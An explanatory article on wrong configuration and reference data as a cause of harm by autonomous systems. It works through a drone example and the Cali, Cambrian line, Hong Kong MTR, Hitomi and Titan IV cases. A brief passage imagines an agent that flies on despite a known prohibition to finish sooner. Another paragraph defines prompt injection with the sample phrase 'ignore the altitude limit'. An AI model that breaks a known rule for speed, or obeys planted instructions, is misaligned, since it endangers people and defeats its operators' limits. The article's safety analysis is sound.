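# Wrong configuration and reference data as a cause of harm by autonomous agents

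## How a system can follow its rules and still do harm

Automated systems act on data that somebody else supplied. A train's computer stores speed limits, an autopilot stores the positions of airports and radio beacons, and a program that deletes unused servers works from a list of them. If the data is wrong, the system can follow every rule its designers wrote and still wreck a vehicle or destroy somebody's records. Some safety engineers treat wrong data as a separate hazard from broken parts and faulty software.

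An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. This includes conventional automation, such as an autopilot, and programs built on a language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. In such a program, ordinary code called the harness runs the model's tool calls (a search, a database query, a command to a server) and returns the results. The model's only information about the world comes from these results, its training and its instructions.

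### Configuration data and reference data

Configuration data sets up a general system for a particular job. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), a handbook from a professional network of safety engineers, follows European aviation rules in defining it as data that "configures a generic software system to a particular instance of its use". For example, a manufacturer can sell the same flight-data processor to many control centres, and someone then sets up each one for its airspace by entering the local airways, reporting points, navigation aids and airports. Limits, control parameters and network settings are also configuration data.

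Reference data is what a system consults as a description of the world, such as maps, schedules, inventories and manuals. The distinction between reference data and configuration is loose. In *Data Integrity*, a doctoral study of data in safety systems, Faulkner (2004) puts the description of a railway's track and the parameters of its equipment in one class. He separates these from status data from sensors and other systems, operational data such as a restriction that an operator enters after a phone call, and schedules of planned movements.

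Engineers build systems this way because it is cheap and flexible. One product can serve many sites, and engineers can change how it works at one site by editing data instead of code. Faulkner complains that developers then assume their software tests have covered any data the system may later receive. He considers this assumption almost certainly unjustified unless they designed for it. A complex control system may hold hundreds of thousands of configuration items, many of which depend on one another.

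The Safety-Critical Systems Club concedes that data cannot cause or prevent harm by itself, because something has to act on it. The data therefore has to be good enough for its given use. Engineers break this requirement down into data properties, which are qualities the data must have for its use to be safe, such as completeness, accuracy or timeliness. The Club lists two dozen of these properties and uses a data safety assurance level (DSAL) to grade how rigorously an organisation must demonstrate them.

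### The rule, the data and the world

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) starts from control theory, in which any controller, human or automated, needs a model of what it controls. A simple thermostat's model may contain little more than the current temperature and the set temperature, while the model used in air traffic control has many variables. The controller uses its model to choose actions, so accidents can happen when the model does not match what is being controlled.

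A little notation makes the failure exact. Let g be a safety rule, a test that comes out true when an action is acceptable under some description of the situation. The software evaluates g(action, data). Safety needs g(action, world). Harm follows when the first holds and the second does not. Testing the rule more thoroughly will not uncover this, because there is nothing wrong with the rule. (The opposite mismatch also occurs: the data rules out an action that would have been safe, and the system refuses to do something useful.)

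A hypothetical drone must stay at least 30 m above the ground. Its map lists a hill as 120 m above sea level, but the hill is actually 165 m. The drone flies toward it at 150 m above sea level. The software subtracts 120 from 150 and gets a clearance of 30 m, which satisfies the rule. The drone hits the hill 15 m below the summit.

True clearance equals the clearance on the map minus the error in the map, so here it was 30 − 45 = −15 m. A larger safety margin helps as long as it exceeds the error. If the rule had required 75 m of clearance on the map, this drone would have passed over with 30 m to spare. Designers can choose a sensible margin when they know roughly how large the error may be, for example from a survey's stated accuracy, but they have no such figure for a hill that someone left off the map.

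The drone could have caught the error with an independent check, but a plausibility check could have missed it. A plausibility check tests whether a value lies in a believable range or format, without other evidence about the world. If the software rejects any hill outside 0 to 500 m, it accepts both the map's false height of 120 m and the true height of 165 m, so it cannot distinguish them. An independent check compares the value with evidence from a different source, such as a downward-looking altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly. If no ground on the route is higher than 120 m, a drone at 150 m should never get a reading below 30 m, so a reading of 29 m would contradict the map.

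That reading may come late. On a slope that rises one metre in four, the ground climbs from 120 m to the drone's height over 120 m of flight, so a drone flying at 10 m per second has twelve seconds to respond. At a cliff it would have no warning, because the altimeter points down, not ahead. The reading also doesn't show which source is wrong, since the beam may have struck a treetop. A second map would not be an independent check if its publisher had copied the first.

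A check improves safety only if its result changes what the system does. Adoption means using a wrong value in the final answer or action, whether or not the system checked it. Abstaining means declining to answer or act because the data cannot be trusted. If a drone's altimeter indicates that a figure on its map is wrong, the drone adopts the figure if it logs the warning and flies on, and abstains if it stops and hovers.

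### How data goes wrong

The hill's record could have become wrong in several ways, and a defence against one may not protect against another. The true height is 165 m in every row below.

| Kind of error | What happened to the record | Height in the drone's software |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | A storage fault flipped one binary digit | 37 m |
| Mistyped | A clerk keyed 115 for 165 | 115 m |
| Missing | Nobody surveyed the square, and the program filled in zero | 0 m |
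| Stale | The survey predates a spoil heap on the summit | 120 m |
| Wrong units | The program read 165 metres as 165 feet | 50 m |
| Wrong thing | The record belongs to the next hill | 90 m |

All six values pass the 0 to 500 m check and permit flight at 150 m. Each is a silent fault, meaning wrong data that arrives in the right form with no error message. Faulkner (2020), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, describes data as often "unchallengeable, unverifiable, ubiquitous, unrecorded and invisible". Human supervision is also becoming a weaker remedy. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that the volume and complexity of data in modern safety systems make it increasingly unlikely that a user would spot the errors.

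Alteration is the kind with the best technical defence. A checksum is a short number that software computes from the data and stores with it. If the data changes, recomputing the checksum will almost always give a different number. But a checksum can't show whether the data was right when it was entered. An aviation standard quoted by the Safety-Critical Systems Club defines integrity as freedom from corruption since the original entry or the last authorised amendment, and by that definition the clerk's 115 has perfect integrity. Checks can also miss alterations. The Club describes a data bus linking several safety-critical systems, on which one failed transceiver sent random noise. The receivers used parity checks and cyclic redundancy checks (a form of checksum), which their designers had meant for occasional errors. With noise filling the bus, several messages a second passed as valid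 by chance, with potentially lethal results.

Catching a typing error requires comparing the entry with something the typist did not produce, and two people can make mistakes at the same time. In 2014, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, two independent entry errors led the crew of a Qantas Boeing 737 to calculate their take-off using a weight that was 10 tonnes too low, and the tail struck the runway.

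Stale data was once correct but no longer matches the world. It still has a valid checksum and may have a surveyor's signature, so only its date or a new observation can reveal the problem. Plausibility checks catch some unit errors and miss others. If the program had read the hill's height of 541 feet as 541 m, the value would have failed the check. The true height in metres is 165, and misreading that as feet would have given 50 m, which passes.

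A system can do harm using data that is accurate in every field but attached to the wrong thing. On 20 December 1995, the crew of American Airlines flight 965, approaching Cali in Colombia, accepted a direct approach to a runway they had not planned to use. They had to reprogram the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along its route. The new approach led to a radio beacon named Rozo, which the printed chart identified by the letter R. In the computer's database, R belonged to Romeo, another beacon on the same frequency about 150 nautical miles from Rozo. The crew needed to type all four letters to select Rozo, but they entered R, and the aircraft turned left, towards the mountains. It crashed, and four of the 163 people on board survived.

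Faulkner ranks the duplicate identifier first among the causes. Leveson is more cautious about ranking them and lists seven explanations that fit the same facts, from pilot error to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Her caution seems right. But the crew's mistake was possible only because the obvious entry meant something else in the database, and the computer steered correctly toward the beacon it was given.

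### Why missing data reads as permission

Many rules take the form "go ahead unless something forbids it". The software checks that the action violates none of the restrictions on a list. If the list is empty, this test is true for any action, which logicians call vacuous truth. The result is the same whether the list is empty because no restrictions exist or because a file failed to load.

Railway signalling is an ordinary example of a system that can follow its rules and still do harm. An interlocking, the device that sets points and signals so that trains cannot conflict, checks each command against its rules before accepting it. According to Faulkner, a signaller who wants to keep trains off a stretch of line places an electronic token, called a collar, that disables part of it. If nobody places the collar, a command to send a train there can pass the interlocking's checks.

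Default values have a similar effect. Programmers often fill an empty field with a neutral value such as zero, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that it may stay there until someone mistakes it for real data. For the drone, zero puts the ground at sea level, the least restrictive elevation on the map. The same guidance describes a Qantas flight on which default settings recorded children as adults, which made the aircraft's weight and balance figures wrong.

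One repair is a validity flag, a separate marker that distinguishes "zero" from "unknown". Another is to reverse the rule so that the drone may fly only over squares with a surveyed height. The drone will then stop wherever height data is missing, and operators who tire of this may well look for a way to switch the rule off.

### Three neighbouring failures

Other faults can also make a drone fly into a hillside. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for analysing hazards, gives four reasons why a controller may issue an unsafe command: the controller breaks down, its algorithm is flawed, another controller sends it an unsafe command, or its model of the process it controls does not match reality. Wrong configuration and reference data cause harm in the fourth way, by making the controller's model inaccurate.

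Harm from wrong data differs from harm caused by broken software logic. If the map is right but a programming error makes the drone skip the height comparison on the last leg of each route, the program computes g wrongly, and the fix is to correct the code. Harm from wrong data also differs from harm caused by an agent that breaks its rules. In that case, g(action, data) comes out false, and the agent has the correct height and a clear prohibition. It flies on anyway, perhaps to finish the delivery sooner, so better maps would not help.

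Prompt injection is planted text that gives an agent new orders, and it mainly affects agents built on language models. Someone hides a sentence such as "ignore the altitude limit" in a web page or file, and the model treats it as an instruction, which changes what the agent is trying to do. If a sentence in the same file gives a hill's height as 120 m, it changes the agent's information about the hill but not its orders.

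Falsified data belongs with honest mistakes because both reach the agent in the same way. In the *STPA Handbook*, the analyst first works out how wrong information could lead to an unsafe command, then adds the possibility that an adversary injected or tampered with it. Some defences are weaker against falsified data. A forger can choose an ordinary-looking value such as 120 m, and can recompute the checksum unless a secret key protects it. An independent check helps only if the forger cannot also tamper with the second source.

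Some accidents are hard to classify as either wrong configuration data or a flawed algorithm. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway, and its wheels skimmed over the water. The software held back the braking systems until it had evidence that the aircraft was on the ground, including a load of 6.3 tons on the wheels. The wheel brakes were unavailable for four seconds and the reverse thrust for nine, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 m down a 2,800 m runway. Two people died. Thomas (2018) stresses that the software operated exactly as designed. Airbus afterwards lowered the threshold to 2 tons. The threshold is a parameter and so counts as configuration data, but it did not record any fact incorrectly. The accident is closer to a case of a flawed algorithm, because the designers had chosen a poor test for whether the aircraft was on the ground.

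### Three questions for every case

Investigators can learn from an accident of this kind by asking what evidence contradicted the data, whether the system could access that evidence, and what the consequences of stopping would have been.

Evidence that a record is wrong is usually available, because the record does not match the world. For the drone, that evidence is the hill. At Cali, it was first the turn, which the crew noticed and began to correct after about 90 degrees, and then an alarm from the ground proximity warning system, which senses terrain with a radio altimeter and does not depend on the beacon database. Whether a system can detect the evidence depends on its design. If the drone's altimeter feeds only the operator's display, the route software has no reading to compare with the map.

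The consequences of stopping vary most from case to case. A drone can hover, using only some battery charge. An airliner cannot stop in the air, and a system that rejects suspect data still needs other data to run on. The Safety-Critical Systems Club reports that the team in a 2020 hazard study had provided for detecting and rejecting bad data but had not considered what would happen if the rejection went on for long. Before the descent, the crew at Cali could have turned down the direct approach and kept to the route already in the computer, which would have added a few minutes to a flight that was running late. By the time the alarm sounded, they could only climb.

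## Train control with missing speed limits and route data

A train, unlike an airliner, can stop and wait when something is wrong with its data. Signalling engineers rely on this, so a train without permission to move stays where it is. In Wales in 2017 and in Hong Kong in 2019, control computers stopped every train during a restart or changeover, as designed, but then let them move again with some of the safety data missing.

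### How a speed limit reaches the driver

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Machynlleth in mid-Wales, then split into a branch to Aberystwyth and a coastal branch to Pwllheli. In 2011 Network Rail, which owns the track, equipped them with a pilot version of the European Rail Traffic Management System. The system replaces trackside signals with a screen in the driver's cab. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains how the system handles speed limits.

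The radio block centre, a computer at Machynlleth, sends each train a movement authority, which gives it permission to travel along a specified part of the railway and includes the maximum speed. The cab screen marks this speed on a speedometer, and onboard equipment enforces it. The radio block centre kept permanent limits in non-volatile memory but temporary speed restrictions in volatile memory, which a restart wipes.

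Signallers type temporary restrictions into a terminal. A separate computer, the GEST server, stores a copy and sends the restrictions to the radio block centre. The radio block centre sends back the restrictions it holds, and the server compares them with what the signallers entered. The terminal then shows the restriction on a map of the line, with green flags if the two match and red flags if they don't.

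In October 2017 there were seven temporary speed restrictions, all on the coast line. They slowed trains near level crossings so that people crossing had time to see them coming. Under the industry standard, such restrictions should not normally last more than six months, but Network Rail had introduced these between 2014 and 2016. It planned to close or upgrade the crossings and did not want to lower the line's permanent speed. If it had made the limits permanent, they would have been stored in the memory that survives a restart.

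### The restart

Just after 23:00 on 19 October, equipment on a train at Machynlleth requested part of a movement authority that it had already given up and that now belonged to another train. The conflict caused the radio block centre to restart, which was its programmed safe response. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. The three trains in the area received no movement authorities until the restart was complete.

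The restart wiped the temporary restrictions. The GEST server should then have sent its copy, but the Operation thread, the part of its program that did this, had stopped. RAIB thinks the likely cause was a corrupted database entry. The server stored each restriction's position in two forms, in kilometres and as a distance from a transponder on the track, and paired them by an identity code. Laboratory tests showed that if the codes did not match when the server loaded the database, the Operation thread stopped with the message "unknown exception". The message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. Investigators could not confirm this because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the logs while restoring the service.

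The rest of the server kept running. One thread exchanged messages with the signallers' terminal every half second, and another did the same with the radio block centre. An alarm would have sounded if either link had failed, but nothing monitored the Operation thread, which carried data between them.

Before releasing the trains, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on the screen with a printed list beside the terminal. But the server updated the terminal only when the Operation thread reported a change. That thread had stopped, so the screen still showed the data from before the restart, with all seven restrictions in green and matching the list. The software should have disabled the button for resuming service when the data was inconsistent, but it enabled the button. The signallers authorised normal working at about 23:19.

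The one visible clue was how the flags came back after a restart. Normally they turn red, disappear and come back one at a time as the restrictions load. With the Operation thread stopped, they all come back together, already green. The signallers' instructions did not require them to watch the flags come back.

### The driver's report

Trains started running at 07:17 the next morning. Three passed over the affected line, and none of their drivers reported a problem. The fourth, the 08:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli, ran at approximately 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 10:02. The restriction had been in place since 2014. Nobody was hurt, but a faster train gives people at a crossing less warning. If they can see far enough to get ten seconds of warning from a train at 30 km/h, they get less than four from one at 80 km/h.

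After passing through the restriction, the driver reported a fault in the information on the cab screen. Drivers on the line still received weekly notices listing the temporary restrictions, and the rules required them to report any that the screen did not show. This was an independent check because the notices did not come through the GEST server. It caught the fault on only one train in four, and too late to slow that train for the restriction. RAIB notes that railway staff rely heavily on the displayed speeds, which may override what they remember from the notices.

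A technician restarted the radio block centre at around 10:11, expecting the restrictions to reload, but they did not. Staff ran trains using spoken and written instructions while they looked for the fault. A support engineer from the supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi STS), advised the technician to delete the server's database and type the restrictions in again. A test train then went through at reduced speed while its driver confirmed that the restrictions appeared in the cab. Normal service resumed at 15:50.

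### Why the screen was not an independent check

Ansaldo's designers had relied on the signallers' visual check as well as the automatic reload. European requirements called for speed enforcement to meet safety integrity level 4, the highest of four grades, which corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The GEST server was designed only for level 2, and the visual check was supposed to make up the difference.

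The check works only if the reload and the screen fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each fails in one restart out of 1,000. Independent failures would coincide in one restart out of a million, but if one fault causes both, they coincide in one out of 1,000 and the check adds nothing. On the Cambrian line, both depended on the Operation thread. The signallers were comparing a correct printed list with an old copy of the same information, so the two were bound to match.

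Ansaldo engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and a team in Spain wrote the program. According to RAIB, no requirement specified that the screen needed its own data path, and the Spanish team probably did not know it needed one. One system requirement was that the radio block centre's regular reports should continuously update the screen, but the software specification had no corresponding item.

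Ansaldo had already removed the danger, unintentionally, from the GEST server it was developing for a French high-speed line. Track maintenance staff there had the terminal and signallers did not, so under the original design signallers would have had to ask maintenance staff to verify the restrictions after every restart. To avoid this, Ansaldo moved the restrictions into non-volatile memory. It could have done the same in Wales but considered it unnecessary because the Welsh signallers were checking the screen.

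### What changed on the Cambrian line

At first, staff had to enter all the speed restrictions by hand after a restart and verify them with a test train. Network Rail later replaced this with a second, manually triggered restart, after which staff checked the upload with a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also checked every day that the restrictions were going out to trains.

RAIB made five recommendations. The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), tracked them in letters with the same title as the investigation report: ORR (2020), ORR (2021), Stewart (2023) and Stewart (2024).

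| Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|
| Network Rail should adopt a mandatory safety procedure for its role as a client buying safety-critical software | Closed, March 2023 |
| Hitachi STS should review its safety processes, including how it identifies weaknesses such as shared data paths | Implemented, December 2020 |
| Network Rail should improve how the industry records and shares lessons from software failures | Closed, March 2024 |
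| Network Rail should preserve data that investigators may need after a failure | Implemented, May 2021 |
| Hitachi STS should ensure that the radio block centre has the correct restrictions after a restart | Closed, March 2024 |

The permanent fix, which Network Rail has used since May 2022, four and a half years after the incident, was to store temporary speed restrictions in non-volatile memory. Stewart reports that tests showed the 2017 failure could no longer happen. He adds that testing cannot fully guarantee software integrity, so the case for the new system depends mainly on its compliance with development standards. Earlier versions of those standards also applied to the original system, so compliance with them gives limited reassurance.

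### Hong Kong's third computer

MTR, Hong Kong's rail operator, had hired a joint venture of Alstom and Thales to replace the signalling on seven lines. In the new system, trains report their position and speed by radio, and a computer called a zone controller calculates how far each may go. The controller must also allow only one train at a time into each conflict zone, a place where routes cross or join. One of these was the crossover outside Central station, a piece of track linking the two main lines.

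*Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by the government's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), describes three zone controllers for each area. Computer A runs the trains. Computer B always has the same data and takes over if A fails. MTR's contract required the contractor to add a third, computer C, to its standard design to restore service quickly if both A and B failed.

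If C copied everything from A and B, corrupted data that stopped them could also stop C. The contract required the contractor to avoid this, but the original software copied everything. In July 2017 the contractor changed the software so that C still received some data every 100 milliseconds, but not six kinds of route data, including the conflict zones. When C took control, it was supposed to rebuild the missing data by combining readings from trackside equipment with fixed data in its own database. Because of a programming error, the routine that combined them never ran, so C's software had no conflict zone for the Central crossover.

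The contractor cut C's link to A and B, which protected C from their errors and gave it some of the independence that the Cambrian screen lacked. But C then had to get the conflict zones some other way, and the contractor lost the data in making the change.

### The collision

A drill exposed the fault in the early hours of 18 March 2019, when the line was closed to passengers. It was the ninth in a series and used 34 trains to simulate a rush-hour failure of A and B. MTR's investigation panel reconstructed the events almost to the second. Its report is in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's paper on the accident, *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019).

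At about 2:34 staff switched off A and then B. C took over, cancelled all the routes and stopped the trains, as expected. A traffic controller then restarted them one by one. At 2:41:32 the controller ordered a train to leave platform 2 at Central, and C set its route over the crossover towards Admiralty, the next station. At 2:43:53 the controller lifted a restriction on the order in which trains used the platforms, so that a waiting train could enter the empty platform 1. Eight seconds later, C set that train's route over the same crossover.

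Both trains were driving automatically. The driver of the incoming train saw the other one and applied the emergency brake, but too late. The incoming train was travelling at 19 km/h when it hit the other, which was travelling at 31 km/h. The collision damaged three cars of the departing train and derailed part of the incoming train's first car. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day, one of them with a grazed knee. MTR suspended passenger service between the two stations until 20 March.

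The panel blamed three errors by the contractor. The contractor's internal documents did not say clearly that C would no longer receive the conflict zones, so nobody designed a test for that change. The program failed to rebuild the zones. Nothing in the software prevented C from taking control without them.

Earlier tests had not exposed the fault, which appeared only when C was in control and two trains needed the same crossover at once. C had been connected since January 2018, and a year later the contractor ran a test with 30 trains, but C was on standby. The panel pointed out that two trains were enough to reveal the fault and that using 34 only made a conflict over a crossover more likely. EMSD later simulated the same situation with the same software, and the simulated trains also collided. Simulating this before the drill could therefore have found the fault without risking anyone.

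MTR had also received warnings from its independent safety assessor, which raised concerns in October 2018 and again in February and March 2019, when it said that the likelihood of an unsafe incident was unacceptably high. But the assessor's job was to assess the system for passenger service, not for drills. MTR's panel concluded that there had been no clear reason to stop testing. One consultancy hired by EMSD listed the unresolved warnings as a contributing factor, while Roderick Smith, a railway safety expert also hired by EMSD, found that nobody had clearly advised MTR to stop. The warnings were about weaknesses in the contractor's development process, so they gave MTR a reason to distrust the software but did not identify which part of it to check. When EMSD announced its findings, it said that MTR should avoid relying too heavily on the contractor.

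MTR suspended all train tests of the new system. Its panel told the contractor to replace the software team responsible and hire an outside software assessor. The panel also recommended that MTR's own safety assessor cover on-site tests, and that MTR consider introducing the third computer in stages. MTR later announced that tests in the Tsuen Wan depot had met the requirements for moving on to on-site train tests.

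### How a lost entry becomes permission

Both incidents began with faults in the programs that supplied the data. Neither investigation found anything wrong with the rules that limit a train's speed or keep two trains off a crossover, but those rules could not take effect because the entries they depend on were missing.

The speed that a train may run at is the lowest limit that applies to its stretch of track:

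permitted speed = min(permanent limit, any temporary restrictions)

Without the 30 km/h restriction, the lowest limit in the list for the track near Llanaber rose from 30 km/h to the permanent limit. Removing an item from a list can never lower its minimum, so a lost restriction can only let trains go faster or make no difference. A mistyped restriction might be too high or too low.

In Hong Kong, C had no record of a conflict zone at the Central crossover. The rule was that every conflict zone on a train's route must be free. With no zone to check at the crossover, C treated the rule as satisfied there and let both trains through.

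Losing a permission, by contrast, stops trains. In Wales, trains without movement authorities waited, and in Hong Kong they stopped when C cancelled their routes. Network Rail told RAIB that most failures of the radio block centre involved missing movement authorities and were not unsafe. This may have made the restarts look safer than they were. Staff could see that a permission was missing because a train stopped, but trains ran normally when a restriction was missing.

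### What a completeness check would have needed

The radio block centre could not have detected the problem from its own list alone, because an empty list can be correct. A person or system needed to compare the list's current contents with what should have been on it, and to be able to hold the trains if the two did not match.

The Welsh signallers had the printed list and could hold the trains, but they had no up-to-date reading from the radio block centre. The screen could have shown when the radio block centre last confirmed each restriction. That time would have had to come from the radio block centre's own message, because a clock on the terminal would have kept running even as the data went out of date. RAIB says that either a separate data path or a monitor on the Operation thread would have prevented the incident. Only the separate path would have let the signallers see which restrictions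 the radio block centre held.

In Hong Kong, C probably had enough information to detect the problem itself. According to EMSD, the fixed data in C's database included an identifier for each conflict zone. The software could have compared these identifiers with the zones it had rebuilt and refused to take control if any were missing. This check would not have caught a zone that was also missing from the database, or one that C rebuilt but wrongly marked as free.

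Waiting would have caused little disruption in either case, because the trains had already stopped. In Wales it would have delayed the last three trains of the evening, and in Hong Kong it would have interrupted a drill. The decision would be harder in daily service, because MTR wanted C to keep trains running when A and B had failed. If C also did not take control, the line would stay shut until engineers fixed one of them.

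Another approach is to make restrictions harder to lose. In a statement that Stewart reproduces, HS1, the high-speed line from London St Pancras, says that the Cambrian failure could not happen there in the same way. Staff can set a temporary restriction with a physical switch in a signalling room and padlock it in place, and the switch stays set through a power cut. If an interlocking restarts, it automatically applies all the remote protections in its area, including any that were not in force before.

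## Spacecraft lost to wrong control parameters

The closest a satellite can come to stopping is a safe mode, in which it stops its observations, turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits for commands. In March 2016 the Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi entered safe mode after misestimating its own rotation. The safe mode then broke the satellite apart, because operators had uploaded wrong thruster parameters four weeks earlier. In April 1999 one mistyped constant in a Titan IV rocket left an American military satellite in a useless orbit.

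### How Hitomi controlled its direction

Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched Hitomi on 17 February 2016 and hoped to use it for three years. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes its attitude control, the system that kept it pointing the right way:

- Gyroscopes measured how fast the satellite was turning.
- A star tracker, a camera that recognises stars, measured which way it was pointing.
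- Reaction wheels inside the body turned it. When a wheel spins faster one way, the satellite turns the other way.
- Thrusters, which are small rocket engines, could turn it when the wheels could not.

Gyroscopes have a small, steady error called drift. An error of 0.01 degrees per second puts the calculated direction wrong by 0.1 degrees after ten seconds. Hitomi's software estimated the drift by comparing the gyroscopes with the star tracker, and then subtracted it:

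calculated rotation = gyroscope reading − estimated drift

### A rotation that did not exist

At 03:01 Japanese time on 26 March, Hitomi began turning towards the bright centre of a distant galaxy. The ground station in Japan lost contact before the turn ended, and the Earth then blocked the star tracker's view. When the tracker found stars again at about 04:10, the software restarted its drift estimate.

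JAXA had set the software to react strongly to the first measurements after a turn, so that observations could resume sooner. The drift estimate therefore jumped after each turn and settled as more star data came in. This time the tracker lost the stars almost immediately, probably because too few bright ones were in view. The estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour, when the real drift was about 0.3.

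The satellite was not turning, so the gyroscopes read almost zero. Subtracting 21.7 degrees per hour from that reading gave a false rotation, and the wheels turned the satellite the other way to cancel it. When the calculated rotation reached zero, the satellite was turning at about 22 degrees per hour.

The tracker was working again by about 04:14, but the software ignored its readings whenever they differed from the calculated direction by more than one degree. An error growing at 21.7 degrees per hour exceeds one degree in less than three minutes. The designers had added this rule because star trackers sometimes give noisy readings. But the rule checked the readings against the faulty estimate, so it rejected the independent data that could have corrected that estimate.

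### Six hours without a correction

The Sun was moving away from where Hitomi's solar panels needed it. The software was supposed to enter safe mode if the Sun was too far from that position, but it calculated the Sun's location from the same wrong estimate of the satellite's orientation. Hitomi also had a sun sensor, but its reliable range was 20 degrees, and normal observations could put the Sun up to 30 degrees off. The designers left the sensor out of this check to avoid unnecessary safe modes, which would interrupt observations. By the last contact, the Sun was about 123 degrees off.

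Ground stations in Spain and Australia received data from Hitomi at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52. The data showed the wrong attitude and abnormal temperatures, as well as low power on the two daylight passes. But on 17 March JAXA had stopped monitoring the satellite's condition during overseas passes and used them only to measure its distance. The 05:49 pass ended more than four and a half hours before the satellite broke up.

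Meanwhile, the wheels were accumulating angular momentum. Electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field normally remove it, but the software can use them correctly only if it knows which way the satellite is pointing. By the 09:52 pass the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to their limit of 120. When they exceeded the limit, at around 10:00, they could no longer control the satellite, so the software sensibly switched to a safe mode that used thrusters.

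### Why the safe mode made the spin faster

The safe mode switched to the backup gyroscopes, sun sensor, computer and thruster equipment. It was supposed to find the Sun with the sensor, without needing the star tracker, and hold the satellite in a slow, stable spin. But the computer still needed a table of coefficients to convert each desired turn into firing times for four thrusters, and six coefficients had the wrong sign.

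JAXA gives a simplified example in which the computer requests 100 units of turning force in the negative direction around one axis. The table below shows the results under the correct signs and under the signs that operators uploaded.

| Thruster | Correct signs: calculated time | Correct signs: time fired | Uploaded signs: calculated time | Uploaded signs: time fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
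| 2 | 100 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

The difference between calculated and fired times comes from a step that saves fuel. Firing all four thrusters equally produces no turn, so the software subtracts the smallest of the four times from each of them. With the correct signs, the smallest time is 0 and the subtraction changes nothing. With the uploaded signs, it is −100, and subtracting −100 adds 100 to every thruster's time. Thrusters 1 and 3 then fire and turn the satellite in the positive direction.

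The fuel-saving step converted negative firing times into ordinary ones. A thruster can't fire for a negative time, so a program that rejected negative values would have exposed the error.

Requests for a positive turn still worked, but requests for a negative turn also produced a positive one. Once the satellite was spinning in the positive direction, each attempt to slow it made it spin faster. It was turning at about 0.006 degrees per second when it entered safe mode. JAXA calculated that the boom carrying one of the satellite's instruments would break off at 90 to 125 degrees per second, depending on the axis, and the solar panels at about 150.

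JAXA estimates that the satellite broke up at about 10:37. It gave up trying to recover Hitomi on 28 April. The satellite had cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*

### How the wrong signs reached the satellite

On 28 February Hitomi extended the boom, which changed the spacecraft's balance, so some control parameters had to change too. Three days earlier, JAXA and the company that supported its operations had decided to update the thruster coefficients as well, using the thrusters' actual performance in orbit. The pre-launch plans did not include this update.

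An operator at the company used two software tools. The first produced coefficients with negative signs for turns in the negative direction, but the second needed only positive ones, so the operator was supposed to remove the minus signs by hand. The operator had used the tools before but had never done this job and did not know about this step. The tools' developers had built them for their own tests, and nobody had written a manual.

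The company had a simulator that could have tested the result. One operator asked another to run it but did not explain that the thruster coefficients had changed and needed verification. Nobody verified them, and JAXA ordered the upload without confirming that the company had.

After the accident, JAXA set three technical rules for its other satellites. Software should not reject star tracker data for long periods. It should use independent evidence, such as sun sensors or the power from the solar panels, to detect a wrong attitude. Operators should normally upload only parameters that engineers verified before launch, and should test any others on a simulator first. Japan launched a replacement satellite, XRISM, in 2023.

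### The Titan IV's missing roll rate

Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* analyses the 1999 loss using the Air Force accident board's report. The Titan IV carried a Milstar communications satellite, which its Centaur upper stage was supposed to take to an orbit 22,300 miles up. The satellite cost about $800 million and the launcher another $433 million.

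Centaur's navigation unit measured roll, the rotation around Centaur's long axis. A digital filter removed a particular frequency from the measurements so that Centaur would not react to fuel sloshing inside the satellite. One of the filter's five constants should have been −1.992476, but the flight file contained −0.1992476.

The mistyped constant reduced the roll rate to zero or nearly zero, rather than to a tenth of its correct value. This can happen in a standard filter with five constants, which calculates each output from recent inputs and its own last two outputs. If the constants applied to those two outputs are a and b, a steady input produces an output proportional to 1/(1 + a + b). Suppose the mistyped constant was a, which changed from −1.992 to −0.199. For the original filter to be stable, b must lie between 0.992 and 1, so the correct value of 1 + a + b is less than 0.008. The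 error raises that sum to about 1.8, which makes the output more than 200 times smaller.

The flight control software therefore received a roll rate near zero even though Centaur was rolling. Its commands made Centaur rock in roll, which sloshed the fuel and eventually disturbed Centaur's motion in the other two axes. Centaur was tumbling when its first engine burn ended. Small thrusters steadied it in two axes but used almost 85% of their propellant, and it was still rocking in roll. It tumbled again during the second burn, and the thrusters ran out of propellant soon afterwards. The satellite ended up in an orbit between 549 and 3,347 miles high.

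The satellite's manufacturer had asked for the filter early in the design of the first Milstar and later found it was unnecessary. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, kept it for consistency between flights.

### How the constant passed its reviews

Lockheed Martin's control engineers had calculated the right value and sent it to the software group in a memo in December 1997. The memo also gave the location of an electronic copy, but that copy was gone when a software engineer assembled the flight file in February 1999. The engineer had to collect more than 700 constants from different sources. He started from another file, in which he had to change only the filter's five values, and typed them in. He entered the exponent of one value as 0 instead of 1, so the digits were right but the decimal point was in the wrong place.

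Several groups then checked the software or its constants:

| Check | Values used | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| A control engineer compared a printout with the memo | Flight values | The two lists used different number formats, and he overlooked the exponent |
| Lockheed Martin's quality staff reviewed the sign-off report | None | They checked only that it had the right signatures |
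| Lockheed Martin's laboratory simulated the system | Original design values | These included the correct constant |
| Analex, an independent contractor, tested the software in Denver | Default values | These did not include the error |
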